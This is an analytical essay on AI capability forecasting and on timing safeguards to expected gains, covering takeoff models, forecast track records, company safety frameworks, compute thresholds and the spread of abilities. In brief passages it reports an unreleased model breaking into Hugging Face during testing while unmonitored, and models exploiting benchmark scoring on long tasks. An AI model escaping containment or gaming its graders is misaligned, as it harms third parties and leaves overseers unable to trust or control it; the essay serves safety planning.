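Naam wrote in September, before METR's assessment, and argued partly from the lack of any signs of runaway acceleration. If AI has raised Anthropic's pace to 1.7 times its old level, the same reasoning implies that each 10% improvement leads to about 4% of further improvement. This comparison is rough because METR measured the speed of progress at one time, not the effect of one improvement on the next. It suggests that the feedback is stronger than Naam estimated but still too weak to sustain itself. The feedback could strengthen as models take over more of the research, so an explosion remains possible later.

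### The case for an explosion in 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks it probably will strengthen. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The group defines this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work (Top-Expert-Dominating AI) would arrive before 2028.

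METR's report influenced them more than any other evidence. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave a 1.7-fold speedup by November less than a 4% chance. They then tried several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent improvement in research judgment along a straight line gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Most of these methods leave out further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late.

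The dates are less independent than they seem, because most of the inputs come from one company, Anthropic. If a trend was measured over an unusual year there, or if its staff tend to overstate how much AI helps them, several of the forecasts would be distorted together. The extrapolations also assume that, as AI progresses from helping researchers to replacing them, it won't encounter a kind of work that it learns much more slowly.

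The group's August forecast shows how much the starting estimate matters. It predicts when there will be an Automated Coder, an AI system good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group's simple model takes the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtracts 1, and assumes that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speedup of 20. The remainder must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028. With a present speedup of 1.2, the top of the range METR had measured, it would arrive about a year later.

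### One assumption that moves the date by 20 months

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, tested the assumption that all research judgment improves equally fast. The model behind this test adapts the AI Futures Project's and divides research into three steps. Researchers find an improvement in small experiments. Some of the gain carries over when they train a large model, and ronbodkin calls this share "transfer". Some of what carries over makes the model more useful in practice, and the share that does depends on "validity", or how well the measured score reflects what the researchers really want.

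Suppose a new training method raises scores by 20% in small tests. If half of that gain carries over to a large model, and half of what carries over reflects real usefulness, the final benefit is 5%. AI can practice making gains carry over, because the large run produces a score to compare with the small one. Making scores reflect real usefulness is much harder to practice, because researchers may learn only after long use that a score was misleading.

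In the AI Futures Project's model, research judgment improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, which would take an average researcher past about 99.9% of colleagues. ronbodkin keeps this rate for transfer but lowers it to 0.5 standard deviations for validity, which would take the same researcher past only about 69% of them. Compute grows by about 180% a year in both versions.

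With the faster rate for both, the model forecasts Top-Expert-Dominating AI in June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027. Using the slower rate for validity moves the forecast to February 2029, which is 27 months after ronbodkin's November 2026 post instead of 7.

No trend measured so far shows which rate is right. Sherburn's results mostly concern judgment about experiments with a clear score, so they support fast improvement in something like transfer. Baig and colleagues' comparison of proposals comes closer to measuring validity, but it gives one low score for one model, not a rate of improvement. Forecasters therefore have hardly any evidence for choosing the number that moves the date most. This is also true of the baseline in ronbodkin's model, and even the 2029 date assumes that validity improves steadily.

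### Forecasts decades apart

The latest long-range forecasts concern several milestones, some much harder to reach than others.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 (one median for each forecaster) |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
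| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| ronbodkin | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | February 2029 |

An AI system could automate programming long before it could do every office job, so the dates for different milestones are not directly comparable. But once AI can do AI research, the remaining milestones might follow soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects a company with a Superhuman AI Researcher to reach Top-Expert-Dominating AI quickly by using the researcher to build better models.

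The date of a forecast also matters, because METR's assessment led many people to revise their views. In December 2025, Patel thought AI might need another 5 to 10 years to learn on the job as well as humans do. Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Many others remain skeptical, and Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below half.

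The AI Futures Project has also moved its forecasts in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. Eleven months later, the group moved its forecasts earlier after seeing evidence of a larger speedup. Both changes were reasonable given the group's beliefs about the feedback, but they show that a single median date deserves little trust.

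The width of the individual forecasts is more informative. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by October 2070, a range of more than 40 years for one comparatively narrow milestone. A range that wide would be expected from someone who gives real weight both to strong feedback and to feedback that fades. Kokotajlo and Halstead, who worked on the forecast with Lifland, put the 90% date at April 2030 and January 2050 respectively, so colleagues with much the same evidence differed by up to about 40 years.

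People who agree on when AI will automate research can still disagree about how quickly the world will change afterwards. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many who worry little about AI risk expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. Cotra proposes asking how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year after AI took over all their intellectual work. Forecasters who agree on automation in 2028 could answer "two" or "a hundred", and so expect very different 2030s.

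## How forecasts made one to two years ahead turned out

Many forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 can now be checked, unlike those for 2030. A forecast can be wrong about direction (a score stalls instead of rising), date (models reach a score earlier or later than predicted) or size (the score on a given day is higher or lower than predicted). Hardly any of the capability forecasts below were wrong about direction. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most of them concerned the best result any model had achieved, which can't fall.

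### Five benchmarks, one year ahead

Around the end of 2024, 421 people took part in a survey by the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, and forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, forecast three of the same benchmarks for January 2026 by fitting two curves:

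Elo = c × release date + d, and score = σ(e × Elo + f).

Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. The best models' ratings rise in a nearly straight line over time, and the S-shaped function σ converts Elo into a benchmark score. Pimpale and colleagues back-tested six methods on 38 models. Predicting Elo from release dates and then converting it to a benchmark score had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates.

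| Benchmark | Content | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems (expert level = 1) | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | – | 40.7% |

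The survey's medians were almost exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The fitted curves did about as well on software bugs and cybersecurity, but much worse on RE-Bench. They predicted expert level on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model passed it by the end of 2025, about a year earlier than predicted. The interval included the right date, but it was nearly eight years wide and would have included most dates that anyone seriously proposed.

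Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because they had fitted their curves mostly to models from before reasoning training. Some survey participants explicitly allowed for the effect of reasoning models, which could not be predicted from a curve fitted to older models.

Pimpale and colleagues also assumed, in forecasting 87% and 66%, that the model would have the best available software built around it. For the simple setup they used themselves, they forecast 54% and 55%. The difference was already large in 2025, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the bugs using their setup and 62% using the best public one. A forecaster could therefore be right about a model's ability and still miss its score by about 30 points because they guessed wrong about the setup.

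SWE-bench Verified is the one benchmark where both forecasts were too high. The record was already about 72% when many people answered the survey, and they expected it to keep rising steeply. Epoch AI found that all the models it had run on the benchmark, even combined, had solved 87% of the problems, just short of the survey's median forecast.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

The record for longer forecasts looks less balanced. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Most of the numbers come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025.

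| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
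| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd finds that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. Forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

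The FrontierMath forecast is puzzling when compared with the AI Digest survey, whose participants correctly predicted a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Eight months after that survey, Todd predicted a lower score for a target date one year later, and was still more optimistic than most of the panel. Forecasts can evidently depend as much on who makes them as on how far away the target date is.

Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also didn't appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

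A rough calculation shows how much the second mistake can matter. The best FrontierMath score was 2% when the survey opened and 40.7% a year later. If the score kept rising by the same number of points per year, it would reach about 70% by September 2026. If the odds of success kept multiplying by the same factor each year, it would reach about 90%, close to the actual 94%. But the result of this better method depends heavily on the starting score. o3 had raised the record to 24% soon after the survey opened, and starting from that score gives only 55%.

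### Eight hours by August, 24 by December

Some people allowed for faster progress than occurred. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt looked back at arguments for very fast progress that had seemed reasonably compelling. He had considered it plausible, though not the most likely outcome, that a large expansion of reinforcement learning could work well enough for models to reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

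The scenario was therefore 3.5 times too high on the target date. Models passed eight hours at most six months late, since Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours by February 2026. A delay that short can produce an error this large because the horizon has been doubling every few months.

Greenblatt responded to a few disappointing months by forecasting a doubling every 170 days for the next two years and cutting the estimated chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. In 2026, after a few impressive months, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the estimated chance of this happening by the end of 2028 to just under 30%.

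Cotra's forecast for 2026 seemed to err in the opposite direction, by being too low. On January 14, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and put the 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

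That retraction may have been premature. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that included both almost no progress since the previous model and a result already above Cotra's 80th percentile for December. Cotra relied less on the estimate than on individual results. Of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Even these results need some discounting. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports a review which found that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks of this length were illegitimate, because the models had exploited the scoring.

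In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. Cotra's question stays open until December 31, but so far the January median of 24 hours is much closer than the March guess of 100. This doesn't prove the March guess wrong, because that guess concerned tasks like those in the suite METR had then, and Newsroom America reports that the November update added some longer and more open-ended tasks. Models might have a longer horizon on the older kind of task, but METR can no longer measure it. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that results above 16 hours on the old suite are unreliable, and nearly all of Cotra's original range is above 16 hours.

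### Trend forecasts as lower bounds

Many of these forecasts were too low, which suggests treating a trend as a lower bound rather than a best guess. The old seven-month doubling trend and the trend behind Cotra's forecast both implied a time horizon shorter than the 27 hours measured in November. Fitted curves also underestimated scores on RE-Bench and Cybench.

SWE-bench Verified is the clear exception. Benchmark scores rise more slowly as they approach the maximum, so a trend is a poor lower bound once a score has passed about 70%. Forecasts that assume accelerating progress are not lower bounds either. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario. The group had predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. When Lifland and colleagues graded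 the scenario again in August 2026, they put the pace at 70–90%, but they had also dropped the old benchmark predictions from the calculation.

Trends probably do prove too low more often than too high, but the published record probably exaggerates this bias, because people write more about forecasts that surprised them than about forecasts that came true. The AI Digest survey fixed its questions in advance and reported all the answers, and its median benchmark forecasts were too low only slightly more often than too high. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, also has a complete record: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. Each forecast covered the following twelve months, and many of the misses were presumably events that didn't happen in time. However, participants in a forecasting tournament with cash prizes underestimated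 progress on benchmarks, according to a study published by Open Philanthropy.

Changes in the tests also make old forecasts look too low. When METR moved to a new test suite in January 2026, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over a year, the old rate multiplies horizons by 4.6 and the new one by 6.9. A forecast of a year's growth that was exactly right on the old suite would therefore look a third too low on the new one.

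Most of the apparent error in Greenblatt's forecast of a doubling every 170 days also comes from the rescoring. Starting from GPT-5's original score, the forecast gives about 15 hours by late November 2026, well short of the measured 27, but using the revised score raises it to about 24 hours, close to the measurement.

Nearly all of the forecasts also covered the period when reasoning models unexpectedly improved faster than earlier ones, so ten low forecasts are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Todd had corrected for the faster trend by the end of 2025 and says the forecasts made after that were more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in the nine months to spring 2026, the institute's panelists raised their expectations of AI's impact.

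For checkable software tasks, a seven-month doubling would give 90 hours by November 2027, while the recent, faster rate would give 270. The record supports treating 90 hours as a likely minimum, provided that companies keep adding compute. It doesn't support treating 270 hours as one, because the faster rate already includes the acceleration that earlier forecasters failed to predict.

### Politics, public opinion and mathematics

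Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that AI forecasters have a good record mainly on technical progress. The main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. It correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then turn into agents, and put the largest training run of 2024 at around 5 × 10^25 operations. It also predicted a surge of AI propaganda, an internet split along ideological lines and AI that changes people's political views. Kokotajlo now says that the propaganda never reached the level he feared and that the prediction about political views was probably wrong.

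*AI 2027* shows a similar pattern. Its technical forecasts have been roughly on track, though progress has been somewhat slower than it predicted. It also predicted that China would centralize its AI companies and computing power by mid-2026, but the companies still compete independently. Lifland and colleagues say their biggest error was in forecasting public concern about AI, though they wonder whether they chose a poor measure of it.

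Forecasts in the AI Digest survey had the same weakness. In late 2024, about 0.4% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, but the result was about 0.6%. Extending the trend would have been more accurate in this case, because the forecasters expected the public to react to AI as strongly as they themselves did.

Revenue doesn't fit neatly into Nardo's division because it has a long series of past figures, like a benchmark, but also depends on customers. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but even with the right one, the two- to threefold growth that many participants assumed would have given at most about $19 billion.

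Technical forecasts can also fail badly. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one Millennium Prize problem, Navier–Stokes. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly from expecting a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Forecasters had scores to extrapolate only for the first kind. Whether a forecast extends something already measured may therefore be a better guide to its reliability than whether its subject is technical. Technical forecasts do this more often, but not always.

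Nardo expects politics, geopolitics and culture to have a growing influence on how AI develops. Some of Nardo's open questions also bear on the technical forecasts. One is whether tensions over Taiwan will disrupt the supply of chips, which every trend line in this record depends on.

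## Safety planning for gains that are expected

Safeguards take time to build, so a safety team that waits until a dangerous ability appears will usually be late. If the ability is a de-risked gain, the team can instead treat its arrival as a planning assumption. It can take the earliest plausible arrival date and subtract the safeguard's lead time, the time needed to build it and put it in place, to find the latest date on which work can safely start. Planning around the median arrival date would make the safeguard late about half the time.

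### Counting back from a threshold

Suppose a company decides that it needs a new monitoring system before its agents reach a time horizon of 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time software work. The best public models had a horizon of about 27 hours in November 2026, so the threshold is

log₂(160/27) ≈ 2.6

doublings away. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models will reach it in about nine months, in late August 2027. If they double every seven months, it will take about 18 months, until May 2028. Either way, the gain counts as de-risked.

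| Lead time of the safeguard | Start by, if horizons double every 3.6 months | Start by, if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | May 2027 | February 2028 |
| 9 months | November 2026 | August 2027 |
| 18 months | February 2026 | November 2026 |

If a safeguard takes nine months to develop, work on it has to start now for it to be ready under the faster rate. If it takes 18 months, it is already late under the faster rate, and work has to start now even under the slower one.

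These dates are for public models, but some dangers begin before a model is released. In the summer of 2026, for example, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Safeguards against malicious users can wait until release, but safeguards against the model's own behavior have to be in place while the company is training and testing it. If a company's internal models are three months ahead of its public ones, it has six months left to prepare the latter safeguards instead of nine.

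### The price of being early or late

A planner who starts now may have the safeguard ready too soon, and one who waits may need it before it exists. Suppose the company gives a probability p to the faster rate and otherwise expects the slower one. If it starts now and growth is slow, the safeguard is ready nine months early. If it waits nine months and growth is fast, it goes nine months without protection. Let e be the monthly cost of having the safeguard early and h the monthly cost of lacking it. Starting now is cheaper on average when

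p × h > (1 − p) × e.

If p is 20%, a month without the safeguard has to be more than four times as bad as a month of having it early. This condition is easy to meet for a safeguard against a major cyberattack and harder for one against a minor nuisance.

Introducing safety measures early can still be expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring samples every token, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds roughly 20% to compute costs. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on the work it monitors, nine months of unnecessary monitoring would cost $1.5 billion. A company can avoid most of that cost by building the monitor early, to allow for lead time, and leaving it switched off until it is needed.

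An early safeguard may also be the wrong one. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, called for stronger protections once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later the company decided that this ability, at the level first considered, did not require those protections, and it used the threshold to trigger further tests instead. Work done specifically for the old threshold would have been partly wasted.

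OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows the damage that late safety planning can do. According to Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Afterwards, it paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. If the machines sat idle, the two-week pause wasted as much compute as monitoring would use in ten weeks at 20% of capacity, without counting the harm to Hugging Face.

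A company can also make up for a late start by delaying the model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic will use the delay to develop new protections and may extend it in January. But six weeks is only about a sixth of a nine-month lead time.

Waiting a few months would reveal little about which growth rate is right. By late February 2027 the faster rate gives a horizon of about 48 hours and the slower one about 36, but estimates of long horizons have error bars much wider than that difference. Success on 27-hour tasks would be easier to measure, but on METR's curve it would be 64% at the faster rate and 57% at the slower one. METR would need around 200 different tasks of that length to distinguish the two with reasonable confidence, and its whole January suite had 228 tasks of all lengths. It makes more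 sense to start with the cheap parts of the safeguard, such as design and hiring, and leave the expensive parts until the evidence improves.

### Forecasts in company frameworks

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that name dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards required at each level. These frameworks need some kind of forecast, because models keep improving between tests.

Anthropic's 2023 policy built the forecast into its testing schedule and safety buffer. The company was to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. It also aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model would reach the warning threshold at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If effective compute grows about sixfold a year, the buffer lasts a year. A model could pass the warning threshold just after a test,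 but the next test would come within three months, leaving the company at least nine months to prepare.

In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the three-month interval to six and dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic (2026) explains that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, and that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer because its methods could not predict one with confidence. The company thought this was a small risk while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. It was right to drop a number it could not support, because a sixfold buffer requires a tested relation between effective compute and a particular dangerous ability, and such relations are often missing. But replacing the buffer with informal estimates also removed a guaranteed amount of warning.

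The version now in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer ties testing to effective compute. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These extra analyses matter because, at the faster rate, time horizons would more than triple in six months. Anthropic itself decides which differences count as significant. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, calls the reports a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

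The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safeguards with target dates, which makes some lead times visible. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. It had moderate confidence of succeeding by January 1, 2027, and finished on October 6, 2026, after seven and a half months. At the faster rate, time horizons grow about fourfold in that time, so a safeguard has to suit the models that will exist when it is finished.

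OpenAI had much less time to prepare for its Astra model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set capability thresholds for a few severe dangers, including cyberattacks. In the weeks before August 18, 2026, preliminary evidence emerged that Astra might meet the highest cybersecurity threshold, Critical, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. On August 18, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

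Most safeguards take longer than a few weeks to build, but the improvement was hardly surprising after cybersecurity scores rose rapidly in 2025. OpenAI could not have known when a model would become Critical, but it could have assumed a large rise in cyber ability and prepared for it. It has since moved its checks to an earlier stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, not only before releasing the model.

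Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in 2025, came closer to a rule for expected gains. The company ran early-warning tests with an alert threshold, which it set low enough to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. A complete rule would allow for the safeguard's lead time as well. With tests six months apart and a safeguard that takes nine months, the alarm has to sound 15 months before the danger. For a dangerous level of 160 hours, the alert threshold should therefore be

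160 / 2^(15/3.6) ≈ 9 hours

at the faster rate, or about 36 hours at the slower one. Public models passed nine hours in February 2026. An alert threshold that covered only the six months between tests would be about 50 hours, which they have not yet reached.

### The EU's forecasting duty

The safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to define tiers of risk and estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they must justify the estimate and state their assumptions. They must also leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, partly because a model's capabilities can improve after the assessment.

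OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law on frontier AI. Signatories to the Code must also describe the safeguards that each tier would require, so they already have most of what they need to work out when to start preparing them. If a company also stated how many months each safeguard takes, regulators could see whether it should already have started.

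The duty works best for gains that near-term scaling is expected to bring. A company can give a reasonable range of dates for when AI will complete longer software tasks, but its range for an ability that needs a new method may be too wide to set a start date for safety work. The record of past forecasts suggests that regulators should pay most attention to the early end of the range.

### Training compute as a legal trigger

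Legislators who want duties to apply before a dangerous model exists need something they can measure in advance, and they have mostly chosen training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, also uses 10^26.

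*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for this approach. A developer can estimate the compute before training begins, and a regulator can check the figure with the company that supplied the chips. Developers can't easily evade the threshold, because using less compute generally produces a weaker model. Small companies stay exempt because they can't afford such large runs. None of the alternatives has all these advantages. Capability tests, for instance, track danger more closely, but nobody can run them before the model exists.

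Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators use compute as an initial filter to choose which models to examine. Evaluations, not compute, should then determine which safeguards those models need. The compute filter suits de-risked gains particularly well, because a developer that has ordered the chips for a training run above the threshold can notify the regulator months before there is a model to test.

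The filter has become less reliable since 2024. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, because the scaling laws described pretraining, and later training usually added only about 1% more compute. They knew that later training could improve a model as much as multiplying its pretraining compute by 5 to 20 would, but considered it impractical to measure compute again after every round of adjustments. For some models, reinforcement learning now uses about as much compute as pretraining. A model that used 6 × 10^25 operations for each would exceed a threshold of 10^26 only if regulators counted both. California's law counts both, and the preamble to the EU's act recommends doing so.

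Counting all the training still leaves out inference compute. A model can solve harder problems when it gets more inference compute, as o1 did, so it can become more dangerous after it passes the filter just because somebody spends more on running it.

Better algorithms also make a fixed compute threshold less strict over time. If efficiency improves 1.9-fold a year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023 would have taken about 1.5 × 10^25 three years later. This already appears to be happening. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, and some of those were the most capable models of their time, so a law that relied on 10^26 alone would have missed them.

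Lowering the compute threshold would catch models that became capable without very large training runs, but it would also cover many harmless models from smaller developers. Heim and Koessler suggest adding other triggers, such as test results or the number of users. These would catch capable models below the threshold, while the threshold would still give the earliest notice of very large runs.

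### How long before an ability spreads

A safeguard at one company protects people only from that company's models, and other developers eventually catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with two effects of falling costs. Through the access effect, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Through the performance effect, a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders improve too and usually stay ahead.

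The same thing should happen to language models. If each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute and better methods make that compute 1.9 times as effective, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $140 million in two years. Dozens of companies could afford that. Meanwhile, the original developer could spend $1 billion again to train a much better model.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous abilities will probably appear first at the largest developers and spread later, which leaves everyone else a limited time to prepare. During that time, the developer can warn governments, and defenders can use the stronger model to find weaknesses before attackers have a comparable one. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls the current period in cybersecurity a "defender's window" and expects it to be brief.

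Models with downloadable weights can greatly shorten this period. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people don't have to pay for training, and the developer can't take the weights back or control how people use them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, from December 2026, Raschka calculated that the best such model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models, and that the best American one was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

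If the cybersecurity gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model with roughly Astra's skills by about March or April 2027. Hospitals, utilities and software companies should plan back from that date. Finding a flaw with a better model takes little time, but an organization still has to test the fix and install it on every affected machine, and some old equipment can't be fixed. The time to prepare starts when the ability first exists, so a developer that takes two months to tell anybody uses up about a third of it.

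The 160-hour threshold therefore has two deadlines. At the faster rate, the leading companies need safeguards in about nine months, and everyone else needs them three to seven months later, when a model with downloadable weights reaches the same threshold. A hospital network that needs 18 months to replace its vulnerable systems would finish about two to six months late even if it started now.

Extra time helps less where attack is much easier than defense. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may be true of biotechnology, where a better model might not give defenders enough of an advantage. For such abilities, they recommend that governments prepare ways to restrict their spread. Those measures have to be ready before the first developer publishes the weights.

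## Safety planning for gains of unknown timing

Nobody can estimate to within several years when gains such as learning on the job or fully automated AI research will arrive, so a safety team has to plan for them around signs of progress rather than a date. The warning time is the interval between the first measurable sign of an ability and the point at which the ability could do serious harm. If it is longer than the time needed to prepare a safeguard, the team can wait for the sign before starting work. Otherwise, the team has to start before any sign appears.

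Noticing the sign also takes time. Let W be the warning time, d the delay before somebody detects and confirms the sign, and L the lead time. Waiting is safe when

W − d > L.

When this condition fails, the team has to do only the first L − (W − d) months of work on the safeguard in advance, and can leave the rest until the sign appears.

### A safeguard that can wait and one that can't

A model that changes its own weights while working for a customer might lose some of its safety training, so its developer would need a system for retesting every changed copy. An early sign of this ability would be a model that improves with practice on EBR-bench, Epoch AI's board-game test. Suppose the retesting system takes four months to build, and such models would not be able to do serious harm in real jobs until 12 months after the early sign. If the developer tests every three months and needs a month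 to confirm a result, it still has at least eight months to build the system, twice as long as it needs. Waiting for the sign before building also avoids wasted work, because the successful method may rely on better notes without changing the weights.

The 12-month average is a guess, though, and even if it is right, the warning could be too short. If the warning time is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 22 months, it averages 12 but has a 30% chance of being shorter than the required eight. A company that finds this too risky could design the system now and build it later.

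Protecting a model's weights from a foreign state's hackers takes much longer, because the company may have to change its buildings, hardware and suppliers. Suppose it takes 24 months. The relevant gain is AI that automates AI research, and the sign is an assessment finding that AI does most of the research without help. If progress then speeds up, a model that would be catastrophic if stolen might exist nine months after the sign appears. Detecting the sign takes three of those months, leaving six. A company that started work only then would go 18 months without protection, so it has to do the first 18 months of work before it detects the sign.

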